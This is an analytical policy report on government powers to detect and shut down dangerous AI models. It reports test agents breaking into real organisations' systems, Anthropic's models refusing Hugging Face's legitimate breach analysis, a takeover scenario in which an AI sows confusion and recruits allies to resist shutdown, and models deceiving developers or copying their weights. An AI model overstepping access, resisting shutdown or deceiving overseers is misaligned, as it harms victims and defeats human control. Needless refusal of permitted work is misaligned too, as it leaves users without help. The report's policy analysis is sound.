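If a US company stops using a dangerous model and a foreign state steals the weights, the model keeps running under a rival's control and the company is no longer free to go slowly. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that developers should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he fears, they may be unable to slow down even when they can see their models going wrong. Mowshowitz agrees that theft is a concern but thinks people worry too much about rivals catching up during a pause.

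Agreement between rivals would remove much of the pressure, and it might require only a few people. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, believes that fewer than ten people could slow AI development if they all agreed: the heads of the leading companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. Reed also quotes him as saying that none of the company heads wants to act alone. Early signs of agreement between states are poor. Amodei called for slowing frontier development in 2026, and China rejected the idea, according to a Rest of World headline listed in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

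Containing one dangerous model requires less of governments than a general slowdown does. Withdrawing it puts a country at little disadvantage in an AI race if its companies have other models to use, and the June order did not stop American AI development. Competition is a stronger reason for delay when the dangerous model is also the best one, or when a government is using it for defence.

### Christiano's warning

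On 9 November 2026 Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In the transcript that Wiblin published, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth. Donald Trump, he says, would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. After such a takeover, governments would permanently be unable to contain the systems.

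Christiano added that nobody can derive a probability from a model or the historical record, so any figure is a subjective opinion. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes for much better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Under Stefan Schubert's distinction between warnings and predictions, the 50% figure is a warning, because it assumes nobody takes precautions. Christiano's claim about realistic policy responses is a prediction that already allows for some government action.

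In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae, which cites the technology site Gizmodo. By mid-November he had raised the one-year figure, telling Patel it was closer to 10% than to 1%. He said he had changed his mind about the speed of progress because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science and evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. These are substantial reasons, but an estimate that can roughly double in two months is a poor basis for calculating precisely how long governments have to act.

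Christiano's argument is harder to answer than Bostrom's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the danger staying hidden. He thinks the past three to six months have brought roughly the signs one would expect shortly before something very bad. He doubts people will respond to them properly, and says current methods of risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong.

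He also expects a capable system to interfere with the response. If a government took dramatic steps to shut AI down, the system could create confusion about what was happening and find human allies. Gibbs reports his example of an ordinary person who cannot tell whether the trouble comes from an AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company. Officials would then need longer to establish the facts, and might lack public support once they had.

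The argument is weakest in the step from an incident like July's to a takeover. Wiblin says in his summary that the July agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they did not treat humans as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. Those are large exceptions. Mowshowitz finds the danger plausible, but he suspects that many people don't believe such an incident could grow until humanity was unable to recover, and he lists ways it might end sooner. The system might get its high score and have no further goal, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage.

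Christiano doesn't think it is already too late. He would probably slow development now so that companies and governments have the security and institutions to stop it later, when stopping matters most.

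## The case that shutdown powers would fail or be misused

Some critics worry more about what officials would do if they acted quickly than about officials acting too slowly. A few of these critics take the danger from AI seriously and others call it science fiction, but all of them distrust a government that can switch off a widely used model at short notice. Their main example is the June 2026 order, which kept Anthropic's Fable 5 model from the public for 18 days. They most want to stop or rewrite the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

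### Whether officials know enough

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. But in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could quickly use such a law to end a cyber intrusion, and he expects officials to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems.

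The June order gives him some support, because experts who knew the evidence disagreed about what it meant. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, believed a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could help make a cyberweapon work. The request at issue was to "fix this code". The security expert Katie Moussouris read the underlying research and concluded that the order itself harmed US cybersecurity, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute.

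The government also has few people who could settle such a dispute. Its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The center's funding since 2024 totals about $30 million.

Rasser proposes doing most of the work before the emergency. Under his plan, a better-funded agency would examine every frontier model before release. When somebody reported a serious flaw, officials would have 72 hours to check the claim against results they already held. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), suggests assessing each company's most capable models every quarter, including unreleased ones. Both ideas would help more with a reported flaw in a known model than with an unidentified agent on somebody's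 network, because officials would still have to find out whose agent it was.

Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) would rely less on officials' judgement. The agency could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing safety report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. That would prevent some ill-informed orders, but the agency could not act against a danger that no company or evaluator had yet assessed.

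### The switch as a target

*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. The writers, who are lawyers and technologists, regard this as science fiction. They argue that a mandatory kill switch would not solve the problem and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. They favor rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

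CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a compulsory kill switch could become a hazard because it is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for. In 1993 the National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, which encrypted phone calls and data but gave the government a way to read them. Within a year researchers had found a flaw that let other people exploit the same feature. If banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who captured the switch could disrupt all of them. The article concedes that the Clipper Chip put private messages at risk, whereas a kill switch puts a service at risk of interruption.

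A bigger difference is that the Clipper Chip gave the government a new means of access. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would operate the switch, and the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The developer of a hosted model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June within hours of the order, so an intruder who gained access to that control could already use it. A legal requirement would add the most risk where it made developers build a remote control they now lack, such as in copies licensed to run on customers' machines. Those copies are also among the hardest for a government to stop without such a control.

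An attacker might be able to trigger a shutdown by deceiving the officials who can order one, without breaking into the shutdown system. The June order followed a private report from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Even if that report was honest, a less scrupulous rival or a hostile state could send officials a false one. Unlike stronger passwords, an independent check of the evidence would guard against this.

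A switch may also fail because nobody has tested it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks worked in organisations without a tested way to stop an active AI agent in real time. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a state proposal to make companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* suggests turning off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. Such a drill would reveal which users had no backup, but testing one provider at a time would be safer because it would not expose all of those users at once.

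### What a wrong shutdown would cost

A mistaken shutdown order does harm even if the switch works. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge notes would send patients home later. A bank that uses one to screen payments would have to delay them or let them through unchecked. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, which makes an abrupt stop riskier.

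The best evidence of actual harm comes from cyber defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the June order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Krikorian, who wrote *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. His colleagues had fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an early version of Mythos found them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs across 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those bugs had patches.

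These figures show that the model was useful, but they don't measure the harm the shutdown caused. Only about 6% of the reported bugs had patches, and Krikorian himself says the capacity to sort and fix bugs is what's scarce. An 18-day pause in finding more bugs may therefore have done less damage than the totals suggest. Businesses built on the model were more exposed. Rasser cites Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that told a court the loss of access was eroding its viability.

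Security executives quoted by ITPro recommend that organisations reduce the disruption from a shutdown by listing which processes depend on which models and arranging alternative suppliers for the important ones. They expect small firms to be worst placed, because these firms tend to rely on the same few frontier models.

Governments can reduce it by choosing a smaller measure. Rasser proposes a ladder:

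| What officials find | What they would require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Narrower access, conditions on use and fuller logs |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and controlled access until the developer fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

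An order meant to restrict some users can end up cutting off all of them. The June order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Graduated orders work only if developers have already built the controls to carry them out. This is an argument for requiring such controls by law, as long as the requirement covers more than an off switch.

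### Whether the legal minimum becomes the ceiling

Thierer also fears that regulation would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet the government's standard and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Reason compares AI with commercial drones, for which the United States demanded years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. The comparison suggests that heavy rules can hold an industry back, but it doesn't show that companies stop improving safety once they meet a standard.

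The worry is reasonable if the standard requires only an off switch, because a developer could comply while neglecting controls for blocking one group of users or disabling one capability. But Thierer gives no evidence that AI companies now compete on how well they can shut down their models, so it is unclear what a minimum standard would displace.

Regulators can also leave companies with reasons to exceed the minimum. Anthropic proposes that compliance with federal rules should give no immunity under state law, so injured parties could still sue a company that met the standard. Rasser expects a rigorous government review to become a selling point, as happened with FedRAMP, the security approval that US agencies use when they buy cloud services. Of the critics' claims, the claim that companies would do only the minimum gives the least reason to oppose a shutdown power.

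### Favouritism and pressure

An official who can switch off a company's main product has power over that company even if they never do so, because the company may give way in an unrelated dispute to avoid a shutdown. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, believes this has already begun. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. EFF calls that unconstitutional retaliation, and a court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction.

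The injunction did not concern the June order, which came later, but critics see the same hostility behind both. R Street Institute objects that the government published no criteria and did not act against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the same bypass reportedly worked on it. The institute warns that any later administration could use the precedent against a company it found inconvenient. Sacks, by contrast, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and acted only when it refused. Krikorian notes that the public record does not settle which account is true. Officials therefore had an opportunity to abuse their power, but the episode does not prove that they did.

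Secrecy does damage even when officials act in good faith, because outsiders cannot tell an honest order from a vindictive one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* suggests that the Commerce Department could end speculation about the directive by publishing what the threat is, what steps would resolve it and how likely other models are to pose it.

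People also use AI models to communicate, so shutting one down can restrict speech. Reason recalls a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which its supporters abandoned partly over this concern. EFF bases a similar argument on its work in the 1990s, when it fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the US Constitution protects computer code as speech.

Several safeguards would make favouritism harder. Anthropic would have the agency hold all models of equal capability to the same standard. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it from public money instead of industry fees, and make its powers expire unless Congress renewed them.

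The June order needed no new law, so refusing to create a shutdown power would not remove the danger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a proper framework, the government can regulate AI companies only by stretching laws meant for other purposes. But a new law would protect companies only if officials had to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, places no limit on export controls, so an administration could still choose whichever route had fewer safeguards.

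### What better drafting could not fix

Many of the critics want to keep the power but govern it better. Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process, and Rasser has designed an agency to apply them. A statute could correct secret criteria, unequal treatment and needlessly broad orders. It could also close a gap that CyberScoop identifies in the AI Kill Switch Act, which exempts incidents during structured testing and so might not cover a break-in like July's.

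Thierer, CyberScoop and the Washington Examiner object to the compulsory switch itself. Three of their points would hold even under a perfect statute. Officials will sometimes be wrong, an attacker may capture the switch or deceive the people who control it, and a government may find a lawful pretext for a bad purpose. These are strong reasons to keep the power narrow, but they justify having no power at all only if the danger from AI is small or companies will reliably stop their own systems without an order.

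### Review before or after the order

Most of these safeguards take time, which a dangerous system could use to do more harm. The earlier comparison of a shutdown's cost with the harm it would prevent also works for timing, with daily figures in place of totals. Let *c* be the cost of each day the system is off during a review, and *h* the harm of each day it stays on if the danger is real. If the review reaches the right answer, ordering first is better when

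*p* > *c* / *h*

Suppose a needless shutdown costs $50 million a day, and leaving a dangerous system running costs $1 billion a day. Officials should then order the shutdown before reviewing the case if the danger is more than 5% likely. Over a five-day review, a needless shutdown would cost $250 million, while waiting would cost $5 billion if the danger were real. A faster review reduces both losses but doesn't change which is larger, unless the harm becomes irreversible before the review ends.

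Abuse would lower *p*, the share of shutdown orders that respond to a real danger. On these figures, ordering first is better if *p* is one in ten, but does more harm than good if mistakes and pretexts reduce it to one in fifty. The official who estimates *p* is usually the one who wants the shutdown.

The main proposals place the review at different points:

| Proposal | Before the order | After the order | If the reviewer reaches no decision |
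|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary cases | The agency sues and a court decides | The court's ruling applies | The model keeps running |
| Anthropic, option for imminent catastrophe | No full court ruling | A court must uphold the order within a set period | The order ends |
| Rasser | The agency carries out a 72-hour review | Independent validation and a written finding within 30 days | The order ends |
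| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary consults two other officials | The company may petition the secretary within 48 hours, and may also go to court | The petition fails after five days and the order stands |

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a state proposal with timing similar to the federal bill's. An order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. But officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would also have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

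The default outcome, shown in the table's last column, matters as much as the timing. If an official does nothing, the model stays off under the federal bill but comes back on under Rasser's plan. Rasser's rule protects better against an official who wants to punish a company, but it could release a dangerous model because an overworked agency missed a deadline. His 30 days are also longer than the 18-day shutdown he criticises, so a customer like Legion could suffer as much under his rules if the temporary order were as broad.

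A rule could avoid some of this by requiring more review for larger measures. Officials might block one account or disable one capability immediately, but need a judge's approval within days to keep a whole model offline. That would suit a fault in one part of a hosted model, but not an agent that could copy itself elsewhere during the first, limited restriction. The law would therefore still need an exception for immediate total shutdown, which is the power critics fear most.

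## Would regulators learn of the danger in time?

Safeguards on shutdown orders matter only if officials know that a system needs to be shut down. They can find out by testing models themselves or by hearing from the developer, a whistleblower, a victim or another company.

A developer usually has the best records of what its hosted models do, but it can report only what it has noticed. An authority that tests a model itself doesn't have to trust the company's account, but testing shows what the model can do, not how customers are currently using it.

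Employees may know things that their employer has not reported. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU has launched a tool that lets technology workers alert it confidentially. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former AI company staff in Britain told a parliamentary committee that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage people from raising concerns. Whistleblowers also cannot alert regulators to a problem that nobody inside the company has noticed.

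Victims may know they were attacked without knowing that an AI did it, or whose AI it was. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that after an attack on Britain's welfare department in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature pointed to AI tools. That inference from the attackers' behaviour doesn't identify a model. Burnham also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

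Other companies can also raise the alarm, as Amazon did before the June order against Anthropic.

For an authority that relies on the developer, the time it takes to learn of a danger has three parts:

*t*(learn) = *t*(notice) + *t*(trace) + *t*(report)

Somebody must notice the harm, and the developer must trace it to its own model and then tell the authority. Reporting deadlines limit only how long the last step takes.

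### What developers must report, and when

Three laws and one voluntary code set the main reporting rules for frontier models.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | In force; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
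| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms | Voluntary; OpenAI and Anthropic have signed |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

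The EU duty applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Their developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements, and those that don't sign it must still report. Signatories also promise to send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

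California's definition is narrower than its name suggests. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

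The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the last of these. Lawyers could dispute whether it does, because the agents were in a test, but it was a test of hacking ability that nobody had designed to provoke deception. The Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches fits the case better.

California partly makes up for the narrow definition by requiring large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state also protects whistleblowers and must provide a way for the public to report incidents. Britain has no compulsory reporting. The parliamentary committee that heard from the former employees wants developers to report incidents and near misses.

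Most of the events that trigger reports under these laws are harms, such as deaths, so officials learn of them too late to prevent them. Requiring reports of near misses as well, such as an agent caught trying to copy its own weights, would give officials more warning but also many more reports to read.

The reporting periods also start late. Under the Code, the period runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that doesn't monitor its agents closely can therefore meet every deadline and still report incidents months after they happen.

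### The incidents of summer 2026

Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July show how long it can take to notice and trace a problem. None of the models involved was deployed at the time. The companies were testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off some of the safeguards they use for customers.

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| First known intrusion | 9 July | April |
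| Somebody notices | About 11 July, the victim | 23 July, the developer |
| Victims begin to learn whose model it was | About 21 July | 27 July |
| Public learns whose model it was | 21 July | 30 July |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The company disclosed it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face knew by then that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model powered it. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after that disclosure.

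On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the source of the attack on Hugging Face. It had confirmed this to Hugging Face only that week, roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. An official who read every public statement would have known about the attack from 16 July, but would not have known which developer to contact until five days later.

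OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look at its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had identified three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500. Anthropic told its testing partner and began contacting the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

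The earliest of those incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to discover it, and then another six days to publish. Publishing on the day of discovery would have shortened the total delay by only 5 to 7%. A shorter reporting deadline would therefore have achieved very little in this case, while routine checks of the test records could have cut most of three months from the delay.

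The victims did not reliably notice the incidents. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, but none of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had noticed anything. A small firm or a local hospital would probably not notice either.

### What the delays imply for deployed systems

Developers may detect a misbehaving deployed model sooner than these dates suggest. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and filters it normally adds to a public release, and the company believes those safeguards would have blocked what happened. That is plausible, but it was not tested in these incidents.

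Anthropic could also search a complete set of records once it thought to look. The developer of a hosted model can often search records of its customers' use too, but its agreements with some business customers require it to keep no record of their requests. If a customer runs a licensed copy on its own machines, the customer holds the records.

Dangerous behavior is harder to detect after release because a deployed system carries out so many tasks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, 10 of them dangerous. An automatic monitor catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless tasks. That produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than 1% of alerts are genuine. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days. A large developer can afford that many staff, but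 a regulator could not afford enough to monitor a dozen developers this way.

How quickly people notice also depends on the kind of harm. They would notice a power cut within minutes but might take days to learn that an AI had caused it. Stolen passwords can go unnoticed for months. Most of the summer incidents were similarly hard to notice, so they are a poor guide to how quickly officials would learn of a conspicuous disaster. They are better evidence about the early stage of a dangerous episode, when an agent is gaining access but has not yet broken anything and would be easiest to contain.

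*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note from the US law firm Lowenstein, cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. In October the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, mentioned further incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

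### What the European Commission knew

The Commission could not compel answers when OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office later judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. By 9 October the Commission had sent binding questions to more than 30 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Some of the questions concerned copyright.

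The first round of questions covered, in general terms, security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. On Friday 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon this was because companies' incident reports had not given the Commission an overall picture. It still wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

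Virkkunen added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The second problem is more worrying because, although a regulator can fine a company for withholding a report, the threat of a fine cannot make the company report what it does not know. At best, it gives the company a reason to monitor its agents more closely.

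The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. That was 126 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January.

During those four months, the intrusions were already over and officials were working out whether anyone had broken the law. The period therefore doesn't measure how fast the Commission would respond to a danger still in progress, when officials could telephone the company. But it shows how little a regulator may know about incidents that are already public, and how long it can take to establish basic facts such as the number of victims in its own territory.

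Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers these cases, because it contains exemptions for research before a product goes on sale. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. KultureGeek notes that the Act separately requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them. The research exemptions would not apply to a deployed model, so a company would have a weaker argument for not reporting.

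### What regulators can find out for themselves

An authority with its own experts and access to the models depends less on what companies choose to report. The EU has the strongest legal position. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the office had more than 140 staff earlier in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. In July the Commission announced 38 more, which would bring the total to about 180 if nobody left. Even so, the safety unit's original staff amounted to little more than one person for each company the Commission questioned in October.

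The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the office when it suspects a model poses a risk across the EU. This gives outsiders a way to raise concerns, although most of them see only what companies publish.

Before August, the office needed companies' consent to examine their models. OpenAI offered access to a new cybersecurity model in the spring. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Mythos and declined an invitation to discuss the model's risks with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice. The office can now demand information and access. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation,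 which helps when important facts aren't written down.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much smaller, with roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in funding since 2024. It tests models only under voluntary agreements with developers and has no general power to make companies report incidents.

Britain's AI Security Institute has greater technical resources, and in 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But it too relies on voluntary cooperation, and the parliamentary committee listed the lack of a legal power to access models among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards. The institute's experts could be the first officials anywhere to recognise a dangerous capability, but a company could also decline to show them the model.

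Some dangers are hard to see early, even with good access. In a letter to Burnham in November, the institute warned about AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. Evidence of such a process might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. An annual inspection or a test before release would come at the wrong time for this kind of risk, so an authority would need to monitor the company's research continuously.

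### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had some of the closest outside access to a frontier developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on computing power, and conducted about 15 interviews with staff.

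By one estimate, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible. The same estimate attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, with significant uncertainty. Faster progress gives governments less time to prepare.

Outsiders would have struggled to discover the acceleration on their own. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that it is visible only when the count includes models that Anthropic had not released. METR's researchers also changed their minds several times about what might limit further progress as they received more detailed information. With less access, they might have stopped at one of their earlier answers.

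The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to give even to METR.

Anthropic's reason for not publishing the details deserves some weight. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, argued that they could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But this argument is much stronger against publication than against showing the evidence to a government in confidence.

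The business committee of Britain's House of Commons is now testing that distinction. On 4 December Anthropic refused the committee's request for the full report in a letter from the head of its British and Irish business, Pip White (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee oversees policy and does not run emergency responses, but any authority without a legal right to the evidence would face the same difficulty.

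Independent access can also change the assessment of a risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official who read only the company's public report in August could have missed that possibility.

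Anthropic invited METR's scrutiny, but a less willing developer could have refused it. Governments also rely on METR, which gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with the British institute. This spreads scarce expertise, but if a developer withheld something important from METR, several authorities could miss it too.

### Open-weight models

A regulator doesn't need anybody's permission to inspect an open-weight model, because its staff can download the weights and test them for as long as they like. But they cannot easily see how other people use their copies.

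A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, unlike a customer of a hosted model, creates no record that anybody else can read. They can also remove safeguards or retrain the model without telling its developer. If they rent machines, the cloud company knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it usually has no reason to examine what the model produces.

After the July attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai would have no record of such use on a private machine, whether the person running the model was investigating a break-in or carrying one out.

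This weakens every reporting rule that depends on the developer's knowledge. To compensate, the Code of Practice asks signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report incidents to them. These sources are slower and less complete than a developer's own logs. If a developer never learns that a criminal used its model, its reporting deadline never starts.

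To learn that someone was misusing an open-weight model, officials would depend mainly on victims and on investigators who seize a computer or recognise the model's typical behaviour in the traces it leaves. Cyber agencies already find human attackers this way, so the task isn't hopeless. But victims usually appear only after an attack has begun, and officials who find one user's copy learn little about how many others are doing the same thing. The best warning may come from testing these models on the day of release and assuming that somebody will soon use any dangerous capability the tests reveal.

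## What legal powers governments have to stop an AI system

Even when officials know that a model is dangerous, they need a law that lets them order somebody to stop it. As of December 2026, the European Union and China have AI laws that allow this. The United States has only older laws on exports, emergencies and government purchasing, and Britain has only general emergency powers. The American bills proposing an AI kill switch have not become law.

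Legal powers to stop an AI system can be of little use in an emergency. Some require evidence that the company broke a rule, but officials may have evidence only that the system is dangerous. Others apply only to customers in one country, but people using the system for attacks may live elsewhere.

### The EU's powers over models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate:

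- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model when the company's information is not enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU.
- Article 93 lets the Commission request that the company meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. The European Commission's *Article 93* requires an evaluation first only when officials request measures to reduce an EU-wide risk. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has to be "necessary and appropriate", and talks with the company beforehand are optional. A company that faced such a measure without an evaluation would probably argue in court that it was disproportionate. The Commission also prefers to start with technical talks with developers, which it calls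 its "first tool of choice".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations, lets officials demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the model weights and the machines that host the model. Officials can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what they tested. But the European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult a board of member-state representatives first, so a full evaluation is unlikely to be the first response to an emergency.

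The Commission can fine a company that refuses a "request" under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, but the current text has one maximum for all violations.) Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The fine punishes a company for keeping a dangerous model running, but does not itself shut the model down.

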